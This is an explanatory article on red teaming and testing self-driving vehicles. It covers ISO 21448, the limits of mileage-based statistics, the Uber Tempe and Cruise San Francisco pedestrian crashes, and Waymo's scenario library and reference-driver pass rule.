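# Red teaming autonomous vehicles and robots against unforeseen conditions and erratic road users

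## What is tested, and why road miles cannot settle it

In red teaming, people or programs try to make a self-driving vehicle fail so that its developers find the failure before the public encounters it. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red" team plays the enemy. For road vehicles, testers largely stage dangerous situations, such as a driver running a red light or a person tampering with a sensor. Developers of robots that move among people face much the same task. Developers also use more conventional tests, checking a vehicle against a list of requirements and driving it for very large distances. Much of the debate about the safety of these vehicles is over what each method can prove.

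Before Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi subsidiary, started driverless rides in San Francisco, it added a test in which a pedestrian jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck into the path of the approaching car. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022), written entirely by Waymo employees, describes this scene among others. Waymo's testers stage many such scenes on a closed track, using a mannequin as the pedestrian where a real person would be in danger.

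This scene illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. The car is the vehicle under test, which many papers call the ego vehicle. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do the whole driving task. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the developer designed the system. When Waymo started in San Francisco, its ODD included streets with speed limits up to 30 miles per hour and excluded roundabouts. A scenario is a described sequence of road, actors and actions that testers can run repeatedly. The pedestrian is the initiator, whose surprising action starts the conflict, and the car is the responder, which has to react. To judge the reaction, Waymo compares it with that of a reference driver in the same scenario, a model of a competent, sober human who is watching the conflict. If a program timed the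 pedestrian's jump to the car's approach to make a collision more likely, the pedestrian would be an adversarial agent, a road user controlled to expose a weakness.

### Three kinds of challenge

A vehicle can fail in conditions nobody foresaw even when every part works as built. The main standard on this problem is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It covers hazards that arise because the specification has a gap or because the sensors and algorithms are not good enough for the situation. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers broken hardware and faulty code. The 2021 draft of ISO 21448, which ISO circulated for a vote, gives the examples of an uncommon road sign, a sensor covered in ice, and a tree that falls across the street 50 metres ahead.

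Erratic road users fall under the same standard, and the draft puts them in one table row with the weather. For testing, it helps to separate the two. A cyclist or another driver reacts to the car and the car reacts to them, whereas a fallen tree stays where it is whatever the car does, so a test involving road users has to reproduce the interaction. Kusano and colleagues include behaviour ranging from routine surprises, such as a sudden lane change, to a driver who enters a junction at high speed well into the red phase or a scooter rider who starts along a crosswalk and then swerves out of it.

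ISO 21448 does not cover deliberate interference. It excludes cybersecurity threats, for which the draft refers readers to a separate standard, and what it calls feature abuse, such as fixing a fake hand to the steering wheel to fool a detector. It does cover misuse that a designer could reasonably foresee. Attackers are treated separately partly because crash records, which give at least a rough idea of how often drivers run red lights, cannot be used to estimate how likely the next attack is. An attacker picks the moment and the weakness, and may come back once a trick has worked. Some behaviour is both erratic and deliberate, such as that of a pedestrian who steps off the kerb to see whether a robot taxi will brake.

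### Red teaming, verification and mileage

Verification checks a system against a list of scenarios set in advance. Each scenario has a pass mark, and the tester hopes the system passes. Kusano and colleagues defend a fixed list because it is difficult to compare one software release with the next if the scenarios change each time. But *Real-world Troublemaker* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from China on track testing, points out that developers can tune a vehicle to do very well on scenarios they know in advance, while its behaviour in other conditions goes largely unexamined.

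In red teaming, the tester studies how the vehicle behaved last time and picks a next scenario that is likely to end badly, because failures are the useful results. Kusano and colleagues accept that this kind of adaptive search is good at finding new kinds of failure, but leave it to other parts of Waymo's programme. Their truck scene falls between the two methods, since engineers chose it because it was hard and then made it a fixed item on a list.

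A successful red team proves that a failure can happen, but it usually doesn't know how often the failure would happen in service. Zhang and colleagues criticize tests that select only the worst cases because they ignore probability and may contain situations that never occur in real traffic. Logged test miles do contain the real mix of situations, at least for the streets driven, but nearly all of them are uneventful, and a developer may drive for years without meeting the truck, the jump and the bad timing together.

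### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448 classifies scenarios by whether the developer knows of them and whether they are hazardous for the particular system. In the 2021 draft, known hazardous scenarios are Area 2 and unknown hazardous scenarios are Area 3.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The team has examined the scenario and the vehicle copes | The team knows that the vehicle can cause harm here (Area 2) |
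| **Unknown** | Nobody has listed the scenario, and the vehicle would cope | Nobody has listed the scenario, and the vehicle could cause harm (Area 3) |

The bottom right-hand cell holds the unknown hazards, and red teaming exists mainly to shrink it. Suppose a van reverses out of a driveway at an angle no engineer had considered, and the car under test reacts too late. Finding this out moves the scenario from unknown to known, but the car becomes safer only when the team changes the software or narrows the ODD to exclude such places, then runs the scenario again to check. Some changes also help against undiscovered hazards. For example, a car that slows down beside every stopped truck has some protection against whatever comes out from behind one.

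No one can count the unknown hazardous scenarios left in the cell. If a month of searching finds nothing new, few hazards may remain, or the searchers may have run out of ideas. ISO therefore devotes a clause to the residual risk from these scenarios, and the 2022 edition added another on monitoring the system once customers are using it. The number of scenarios left also matters less than the rate at which they cause harm, since one undiscovered hazard that occurs every week is worse than a thousand that each occur once a century.

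### Where the tests take place

Only simulation lets a team put a new release through thousands of dangerous scenarios in a few weeks without hurting anyone. Its weak point is perception. Some older methods left out the sensors or replaced them with a correction factor, so the simulated car in effect always knew where the pedestrian was. Kusano and colleagues mostly record real sensor data on a track and feed the recording to each new release. They can change the other actors' positions or speeds in the recording to bring the scene closer to a collision than anyone would risk driving. For scenes that are too fast for a track or need a tram line, they generate the sensor data too, so the result can be no more accurate than the sensor model.

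Closed-track tests use real brakes and sensors. Before each new driverless launch, Waymo runs about 70 scenarios on the track with the same software as in the simulator. It leaves the ADS in control even when the car is about to hit the mannequin. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track did and if, in most runs, the simulated car is level with the real one or ahead of it. This check is sensible and deliberately pessimistic, but it works only with soft targets, so it gives little information about collisions between two vehicles at speed.

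Track tests are also slow and expensive to set up, and the targets commonly follow a fixed path. At a Tongji University test site, Zhang and colleagues tried to make the targets respond to the car's movements by steering them over a 5G network. Their program scores each possible move for danger, smoothness and respect for traffic rules, because a target scored on danger alone could ram the car. They report that dangerous encounters in left turns across oncoming traffic were 3.5 times as frequent as with traditional methods, partly because they used importance sampling, which deliberately over-represents rare dangerous cases.

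In tests on public roads with a trained operator at the wheel, the other road users are real and follow no script. But when a situation turns dangerous, the operator takes over, as he should, and nobody sees what the car would have done. Developers then simulate what would have happened, which brings back the doubts about simulation. Road testing also yields little data on serious crashes. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, gives the example of Google's test fleet, the forerunner of Waymo. From 2009 to 2015, the fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and was in 11 crashes, two with injuries and none fatal. Another research team had tried to compare this record with that of human drivers but could draw no conclusion about injuries or deaths, because the fleet had driven too few miles.

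Driverless service removes the operator and the guesswork that comes with having one. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who are also Waymo employees, call performance on the road the gold standard and predictions from testing a stopgap in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. Few people in the field would disagree. Driverless service also tests things that other settings barely cover, such as remote assistance, in which staff at a distance answer queries from a vehicle or suggest a course without steering it. The drawback is that passengers and passers-by discover any unknown hazard that remains. Even in driverless service, evidence accumulates slowly, as the next calculation shows.

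### How many miles without a failure

Suppose that a fleet has driven n miles without a single death. Let R be a benchmark death rate per mile, for instance that of human drivers. (Kalra and Paddock use the letter R for reliability, which is one minus this rate.) If the fleet's true rate were exactly R, the chance of getting through one mile without a death would be 1 − R, and the chance of getting through all n miles would be

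(1 − R)^n

provided that every mile carries the same risk and that the miles are independent of one another. If the true rate were higher than R, a clean run would be less likely still. To claim with confidence C that the rate is below R, the clean run must therefore be so long that a fleet no better than R would manage it with a probability of at most 1 − C:

(1 − R)^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − R). For a very small R, ln(1 − R) is almost exactly −R, and the condition becomes

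n ≥ −ln(1 − C) / R

In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so R is 0.0000000109. At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3.0, and dividing that by R gives about 275 million miles. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, and when three deaths are expected, the chance of seeing none is about 5%. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

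The required distance depends on the assumptions, but it doesn't change enough to make the method workable. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, it falls to about 64 million miles. If one death occurs during the test, the distance needed for 95% confidence rises to about 435 million miles. Scanlon and colleagues put the American death rate for 2024 at 1.20 per 100 million miles. This higher rate is easier to beat, so a fleet with no deaths would need about 250 million miles for 95% confidence. A larger fleet would finish in fewer years but would still have to drive the same total distance.

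The calculation so far covers the easiest case, in which nothing goes wrong and the only claim is that the fleet is no worse than the benchmark. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it takes to measure a fleet's rate and to show that it is better than the human one. Estimating a death rate to within 20%, for example, requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The years in the table are for the same hundred cars.

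| What the miles have to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, after a run without failures (95% confidence) | 275 million miles, 12.5 years | 3.9 million, 2 months | 1.6 million, 1 month |
| Rate known to within 20% (95% confidence) | 8.8 billion, 400 years | 125 million, 5.7 years | 51 million, 2.3 years |
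| Rate 20% better than human drivers' (95% confidence, 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion, 500 years | 161 million, 7.3 years | 65 million, 3 years |

The distances in the injury and crash columns are much shorter, and a large service can reach them, but driving enough miles to assess the death rate before release is not feasible. Assuming that all miles are alike also favours the developer, who chooses where to drive. Scanlon and colleagues describe a study of one ADS in San Francisco, which found that its early test areas had a lower crash rate than the county as a whole, while the areas of its later commercial service had a higher one.

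*A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) credits Kalra and Paddock's result with starting the field's shift to scenario-based testing in 2017. Scenario-based testing did not fill the gap that the arithmetic had exposed. Kusano and colleagues do not assign frequencies to their scenarios or try to derive a crash rate from them. Kalra and Paddock expected that, even with simulation and scenario tests, developers might not be able to establish safety before the public began to ride.

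### Why new software weakens old evidence

The formula assumes that one system with one failure rate drove all n miles. But developers change the software often, and each release is, strictly speaking, a new system whose failure rate nobody has measured. 12.5 years of driving without a failure would span many releases, and the last one would have driven only the final part of those miles.

Miles driven on earlier releases should count as partial evidence for a new one, because most of a vehicle's behaviour carries over, but a change meant for one situation can alter what the car does in another. Kalra and Paddock note that confirming a change in performance takes many millions of miles, so road driving cannot quickly show how much carries over. The earlier miles are therefore only about as useful as the developer's case that the new release drives like the old one, and that case has to rest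 largely on repeated scenarios. Extending the ODD raises the same difficulty. Waymo's driverless service began in suburban Chandler, Arizona, but its vehicles met 8 to 9 times as many pedestrians in San Francisco and central Phoenix, so a good record in Chandler was weak evidence for the other two.

Comparing releases takes judgement even when the scenarios are identical. In one group of tests with crossing pedestrians, Kusano and colleagues found that a new release had more simulated collisions than its predecessor. The old software had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new software braked earlier and harder but came into contact more often. The engineers judged the new behaviour more cautious. The release still met its acceptance criterion, and they left it unchanged.

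## Uber in Tempe and Cruise in San Francisco: two crashes with pedestrians

Uber's test cars had driven one route through Tempe, Arizona, about 50,000 times before one of them killed a pedestrian there on 18 March 2018. Despite that driving, Uber had not corrected a fault that a single staged crossing would probably have revealed. On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a woman in San Francisco just after another car threw her into its lane. The robotaxi stopped for an instant and then dragged her about 20 feet. Investigators reconstructed both crashes from the cars' own recordings, in steps of a second or less, so we can identify which part of each system failed and what kind of test would have found the failure beforehand.

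### Tempe, 18 March 2018

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, obtained the car's data from Uber. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was a Volvo XC90 on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. Uber's automated driving system was in control, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over if it failed. At 9:58 p.m. the car was approaching the crash site in the right-hand lane of North Mill Avenue at about 45 miles per hour, the speed limit. The road was dry and had street lights. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the median, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

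| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the ADS classified her as | Path it predicted for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Standing still and along the next lane in turn |
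| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Radar detected the pedestrian about 350 feet ahead, and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) detected her 0.4 seconds later. The ADS tracked her until the impact but failed to predict where she would go. Uber's software predicted each object's path from its tracking history (the positions where the sensors had already detected it) and a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along that lane. An unknown object had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary.

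Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history. The woman had been walking steadily towards the car's lane for several seconds, but after each change the software had no earlier positions from which to calculate her movement. When a classification lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software relied on the goal attached to that classification and wrongly predicted that the supposed vehicle or bicycle would travel along the lane next to the car's.

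Classifying her as a pedestrian would have solved only part of the problem. The software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless there was a crosswalk nearby. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only if it had continuously classified that person as a pedestrian. It never classified her as one, which the NTSB attributed to the lack of a crosswalk and a design that did not account for jaywalkers.

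At 1.5 seconds before impact, the ADS planned to steer around the pedestrian on the right. By 1.2 seconds before impact, she was fully in the car's path and the plan no longer worked. Uber defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.71 g, or increasing the braking force faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the delay, the software could check the hazard and the operator could take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

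After that second, the ADS would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its limits. It could not, so with 0.2 seconds left it sounded an alarm and began to slow gently. Uber had not programmed it to brake hard to make an unavoidable impact less severe. The car struck her at 39 miles per hour, having already lost some speed because it was approaching a planned right turn.

The one-second delay was a poor design, but it had only a small effect on the impact speed. Uber limited the build-up of braking to 5 metres per second cubed, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach 0.71 g, which was longer than the time that remained. If it had started to brake at once within those limits, it would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 35 miles per hour instead of 39, by a simple calculation. The car had a much better chance to brake in the preceding four seconds, when the ADS was tracking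 her but predicting that she would stay out of the way.

### The operator and the company

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up again with one second left, and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit. She had been looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. Four nights later, police drove the same car slowly towards an officer in dark clothes who held a bicycle at the edge of the road, and the driver could see the officer from 637 feet before the impact point. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start braking and prevent the crash, and it gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

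Uber relied heavily on that operator but removed most of what might have supported her. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew from two people to one. It seldom reviewed recordings from the cameras facing its operators, even though its reviews between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. It also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its ADS was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. The company had no safety division and no manager dedicated solely to assessing the risk of testing on public roads. NTSB investigators listed these weaknesses as contributing factors and cited research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems for failures, and worse when failures are rare.

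### Which test would have exposed the Tempe fault

In the terms of ISO 21448, a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk was a known hazard. Uber trained its operators for it on a closed course, where they drove towards motorized dummies that simulated jaywalkers. Operators also told the NTSB that they encountered real jaywalkers while the ADS was driving. NTSB investigators describe these encounters as routine in one passage and occasional in another. Uber therefore already had the track, the dummies and the scenario. It needed to repeat the exercise with the ADS in control, at night and at 45 miles per hour, with an operator told not to brake unless a person was in danger.

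After the crash, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, staged a similar scene on a closed course, driving a standard XC90 of the same model year at a dummy pushing a bicycle. Volvo's emergency braking either avoided the dummy or greatly reduced the speed at impact. Volvo also simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The car missed her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors. Both exercises tested the system that Uber had switched off, and the results make it likely that leaving it on would have prevented the death.

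Uber ran its own simulation of the crash with software from September 2018. The ADS classified the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began braking in time to avoid her. This is weaker evidence because Uber's engineers already knew the scenario when they changed the software.

A test for this fault has to include the sensors, or at least their mistakes. If a simulator had given Uber's prediction software a constant, correct label of "pedestrian", the software might have predicted her path across the road and passed the test. The fault appeared when the label kept changing. A red team that knew how the software handled tracking history could have tested for it with little effort by taking a recording of any ordinary crossing, changing the object's label every few tenths of a second, and checking whether the software still predicted the path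 correctly. Uber's repaired software would pass this test because it keeps an object's earlier positions when the classification changes. The company also made crossing away from a crosswalk a possible goal for pedestrians, removed the one-second delay, and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of an impact.

### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

The main source for the second crash is a filing by Cruise (2024) to the California Public Utilities Commission. It contains a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how Cruise dealt with officials, and an annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent on why the car behaved as it did. Cruise was a client of both firms. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) noted that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that the published version of its analysis is heavily redacted. The timings and speeds come from video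 and logged data, so they are more reliable than the judgements based on them.

At about 9:29 p.m. the Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light on Market Street. When the light turned green, both drove across the junction. A woman walked onto the far crosswalk against the signal, passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan struck her at about 21.7 miles per hour without braking. The times below are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

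| Time (seconds) | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −1.17 | 17.9 | She separates from the Nissan |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The ADS starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | 18.6 | The Cruise car hits her |
| +0.23 | | Its left front wheel has run over her |
| +1.78 | 0 | It comes to a first stop |
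| +1.83 | | It moves off again, reaching 7.7 mph |
| +5.8 | | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers an immediate stop |
| +8.8 | 0 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

The ADS correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan up to the first collision. The paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility when it planned its own route. After the Nissan hit her, the ADS classified her only intermittently, and it last identified her correctly about 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her.

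Cruise's software selected its response to a collision partly by where on the car the impact occurred, which it estimated from the tracks of nearby objects just before contact. By then the woman was lying so close to the front of the car that the lidar units used for this could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. Based on this poor track, the software wrongly placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact.

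After a frontal impact with a person, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. After a side impact, it was supposed to move out of active traffic and stop in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but the stored map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position and drove on. The woman's feet and lower legs were in view of a camera on the left side the whole time. The ADS briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Her body resisted the car's movement, and the car finally stopped because the left rear wheel was not turning in step with the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

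### The comparison with an attentive human driver

After the crash, Exponent compared the Cruise car with a reference driver, a reasonable human in the same position. It assumed that this driver would take 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a halt, for a total of at least 3.1 seconds. The Nissan hit the woman only 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Some drivers might also not have seen the first collision because of glare or the windscreen pillar. In the annex to Cruise's filing, Exponent concluded that a reasonable human would probably not have avoided hitting her.

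This comparison is fair to human drivers but lenient on a machine, which should not need two or three seconds to react. Exponent also calculated that the Cruise car could have avoided contact if its software had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact, a deadline that fell about 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her. Yet Exponent maintained that the Cruise car's collision might have been unavoidable even if the ADS had reacted to the Nissan's. These two statements are hard to reconcile, and the redactions make the reasoning difficult to check. Exponent listed the ADS's failure to anticipate that she might end up in the car's lane as a contributing factor. It did not calculate how much less severe the impact would have been if braking had begun after the deadline but earlier than it did.

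In the seconds after the impact, the car clearly did worse than an alert human driver would have. Such a driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without finding out what it was.

### Testing what a car does after a collision

A test for Cruise's fault has to start at the moment of contact, when a collision-avoidance test can end. The car drives slowly into a soft dummy, and the ADS stays in control for at least another ten seconds. The car passes if it stops and stays stopped. Testers vary where the dummy is and how it lies, with limbs under the bumper or out to the side. Some runs should include a false map, or an object track that places the dummy beside the car when the dummy is in front. Most of this could also run in simulation, where testers can feed the collision software a wrong impact location thousands of times.

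The Cruise crash began when a woman was thrown from the roof of another car, which few engineers would have put on a list of scenarios. But the dragging did not depend on how the crash began. A person who fell directly in front of the car might have produced the same misleading track, and a tester could have found the fault without foreseeing the accident. This is encouraging for anyone searching for unknown hazards, because a very large number of different events can lead to the same few dangerous states, such as having a person underneath the car.

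The NTSB recounts that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, included the behaviour of an ADS after a crash in its list of 12 safety elements in September 2017, six years before the Cruise crash. The list was voluntary guidance and gave developers little specific advice on how to meet each element or judge whether they had done so.

Cruise had designed the pullover to get the car out of traffic, which is usually what other drivers want after a minor scrape with another vehicle. A car that halts in a live lane after every contact can cause a second crash. The rule therefore has to balance the risk of moving when someone is trapped against the risk of staying put when nobody is. Moving when someone is trapped is so much worse that doubt about what the car has hit should count as a reason to stay put. Cruise's software instead relied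 on a poor track and moved.

Such a test should also cover remote assistance staff. Cruise's filing quotes notes from an internal interview with one of them, who recalled that "you could see and hear the bumps", while another said the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them, and Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation never established exactly what the team had seen. A drill with a dummy under the car would show whether the staff can recognize the situation and whether they can hold the car still. In San Francisco, the car started moving again only about 1.8 seconds after the impact, so it would have had to wait for the staff.

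### How the two faults compare

Uber's system failed before the impact, in predicting what a person might do, and the remedy is to predict a wider range of behaviour. Cruise's more serious failure came after the impact, when its system misjudged what had just happened. The remedy there is a more cautious response when the car has hit something and cannot tell what or where. In both crashes, the ADS lost reliable information about a person it had already detected, and its design led it to assume the situation was less dangerous than it was. Uber's software treated an unknown object as stationary, and Cruise's treated a badly tracked impact as a less severe one.

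A red team can look for this pattern by finding every place in the software where missing or contradictory data leads to a default, making the data go missing, and checking whether the default is the safe choice. Neither company needed to drive many miles to do this, and driving more would have been a poor substitute. Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles in total before they first injured a pedestrian.

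### What the authorities did

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the Tempe crash, and Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test there a week later. Arizona had not required companies to apply before testing with an operator on board, and by November 2019 it still had no process for approving such tests. The NTSB listed this weak oversight as a contributing factor. It recommended that Arizona vet applications before granting permits, and that NHTSA make its voluntary safety self-assessments mandatory and evaluate them. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car and a top speed of 25 miles per hour.

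Cruise's account to officials did the company as much damage as the crash. Its first press release, at 12:53 a.m. on 3 October, left out the dragging, which the people who wrote it did not yet know about. By morning more than 100 employees knew, including some who were about to brief the authorities. At meetings that day with the mayor's office, NHTSA, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and others, Cruise's representatives played or tried to play a 45-second video that showed the car moving off again. They did not mention the dragging aloud, because they had decided to let the "video speak for itself". In three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency.

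According to Cruise's filing, Quinn Emanuel did not establish that anyone had intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership and a fixation on correcting early news stories that had named the Cruise car, rather than the Nissan, as the cause. The finding deserves some caution because the lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators, and could not conclusively determine which video the DMV had been shown. They were more critical of Cruise's dealings with the press, because the company kept giving journalists an incomplete account after it knew the facts.

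On 16 October NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars drove cautiously enough around pedestrians, after reports of two crashes. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company then halted its operations nationwide. In November it filed a software recall with NHTSA, formally reporting a safety defect to be remedied by a software update. Cruise said the update addressed the faults behind the dragging. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, nine executives lost their jobs, and Cruise laid off 24% of its employees.

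The penalties that followed were for incomplete or false reporting. The California Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500 in June 2024, and NHTSA fined it $1.5 million that September. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to NHTSA and agreed to pay $500,000 to avoid trial. These sums were small for a GM subsidiary, but Cruise never regained its place in the robotaxi business. In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis and use the technology for driver assistance in its own cars.

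## How Waymo tests its cars against other people's mistakes

Waymo's Collision Avoidance Testing programme covers the kind of event that began both crashes, in which somebody else does something dangerous and the car has to react. Before a driverless service opens in a new area, Waymo runs its software through thousands of such scenes. To pass, the car must do at least as well as a model of an alert human driver. Kusano and colleagues described the programme in 2022, when Waymo was starting driverless rides in San Francisco and central Phoenix. They expected it to keep changing, so Waymo may have altered some details since.

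### Building a library of conflicts

Waymo's engineers begin with a small formal language for describing traffic conflicts. Each description combines a type of road user (car, heavy vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian), that road user's start and end points, a manoeuvre such as a left turn, the signs or signals in force, and features of the road. The engineers work through the combinations to make a long list of possible encounters, then remove those that the ODD excludes and those that cannot become conflicts. For example, two vehicles that approach from opposite directions and both turn right never cross paths. The engineers then add circumstances that make an encounter harder, such as a parked truck that blocks the view, a steep hill or a low sun.

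Waymo checks this list against records of human crashes, in case the engineers have overlooked a type that really happens. NHTSA's national databases are useful for this, but they contain little detail about the moments before impact and miss many crashes of certain types. So Waymo also uses dashcam footage, logs from its own cars, and video and sensor data from studies of ordinary drivers. These sources give the engineers realistic speeds and accelerations for the other road users.

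For San Francisco and central Phoenix, the engineers started with the library they had built for suburban Chandler and looked for differences. Conflicts were too rare in the driving logs to count, so they counted situations that could lead to one. Groups of more than 20 pedestrians within a ten-second window were 50 times as common in San Francisco as in Chandler. Scooter and skateboard riders passing fast and within three metres of the car were 17 times as common in the two new areas. The engineers' additions to the library included a pedestrian who suddenly breaks away from a crowd into the road. They varied whether this happened at a crosswalk or in mid-block, and whether the car was going straight or turning.

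The finished library contained over 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist and 52% with another vehicle. Testing every possible appearance of every object would make the library hundreds or thousands of times larger, even without varying speed. The engineers instead choose cases to represent each type of conflict. When a car pulls out of a driveway on the right, for example, a parked vehicle that hides the driveway matters far more than whether the road has two lanes or five.

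### From the track to the simulator

Before recording a scene on the track, the staff rehearse it with only one actor moving at a time. They mark the last point at which the approaching car can brake and a line the other participants must not cross, and a second coordinator reviews the plan.

The simulator that replays these recordings does not run in real time, so the car's software might finish its calculations before the next sensor data arrived, and the simulated car would then react faster than the real one. To correct for this, Waymo delays every software module by its 95th-percentile running time, meaning the time within which it finishes on 95 of 100 occasions in the field. This is cautious because the modules are unlikely to all be slow at once. The engineers also ran the same software through the library about ten times to see how much the scores varied by chance. In 95% of comparisons,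 a group's score changed by no more than 1.5% of its scenarios for collisions and 0.6% for serious injuries. Waymo also repeats about 70 scenarios on the track before each launch, which provides a further check on the simulator.

Simulation also lets Waymo test conditions that its cars have not recorded. Light fog was within the ODD for San Francisco and Phoenix, so the engineers altered the sensor data to imitate fog and ran the entire evaluation again. By 2022, a growing share of the scenes Waymo added had entirely generated sensor data. Simulation is most useful for conditions that no car has recorded, but the engineers then have no recording to check the generated data against. Kusano and colleagues accept that heavy use of generated scenes requires realistic, validated sensor simulation.

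### The reference driver

Waymo calls its reference driver NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". No real person always drives like this, because everybody sometimes looks away from the road. The average driver would be a poor standard because average crash rates include crashes by drunk and distracted people, so Waymo chose NIEON instead.

A model of this kind needs a response time. The United Nations rules for automated lane keeping use a fixed one, but people take longer to respond to a danger that develops gradually than to one that is suddenly obvious. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a study by Waymo employees first released in 2022, explain how NIEON allows for this. For each type of conflict, analysts write down what a driver would expect at first, such as that the car ahead will keep moving, and the surprising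 alternative, such as that it is braking hard. They mark the moment T1 when the first sign of the surprise appears and the moment T2 when the evidence for it is complete. They then fit a straight line to the recorded responses of human drivers who had their eyes on the road in crashes and near-crashes:

response time = a + b × (T2 − T1)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 0.4 seconds and b is 1. If a pedestrian becomes an obvious threat within 0.2 seconds, the model responds after 0.6 seconds. If a car takes 1.5 seconds to drift visibly out of its lane, the model responds after 1.9 seconds. Waymo can make the reference driver quicker by lowering a, which is much like choosing a faster group of people to compare against. It uses a lower a for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles, which holds the car to a stricter standard around them. Analysts mark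 T1 and T2 by hand under written guidelines, and a different judgement about when the surprise began would shift the benchmark.

Once the model responds, its braking increases by 30 metres per second squared every second, reaching its maximum of 8.3 metres per second squared (about 0.85 g) in just under 0.3 seconds. This rate of increase is six times the limit Uber had set for its car in Tempe. Waymo simulates three reactions (braking alone, braking while swerving left, and braking while swerving right) and keeps the one with the best outcome. A real driver has to choose one without knowing how it will end, so in this respect the benchmark is harder to beat than an alert human.

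### The pass rule

Waymo sorts the scenarios into 35 safety groups by type of conflict and other road user. One group covers vehicles that cross the car's path from the side, whether they are turning or going straight. In every group, the ADS must have no more collisions and no more serious injury events than NIEON. It must also meet both conditions across all vehicle scenarios combined and across all pedestrian and cyclist scenarios combined, so good results with cars cannot offset bad results with cyclists. Within a group, the ADS may do worse than NIEON in one scenario and make up for it in another.

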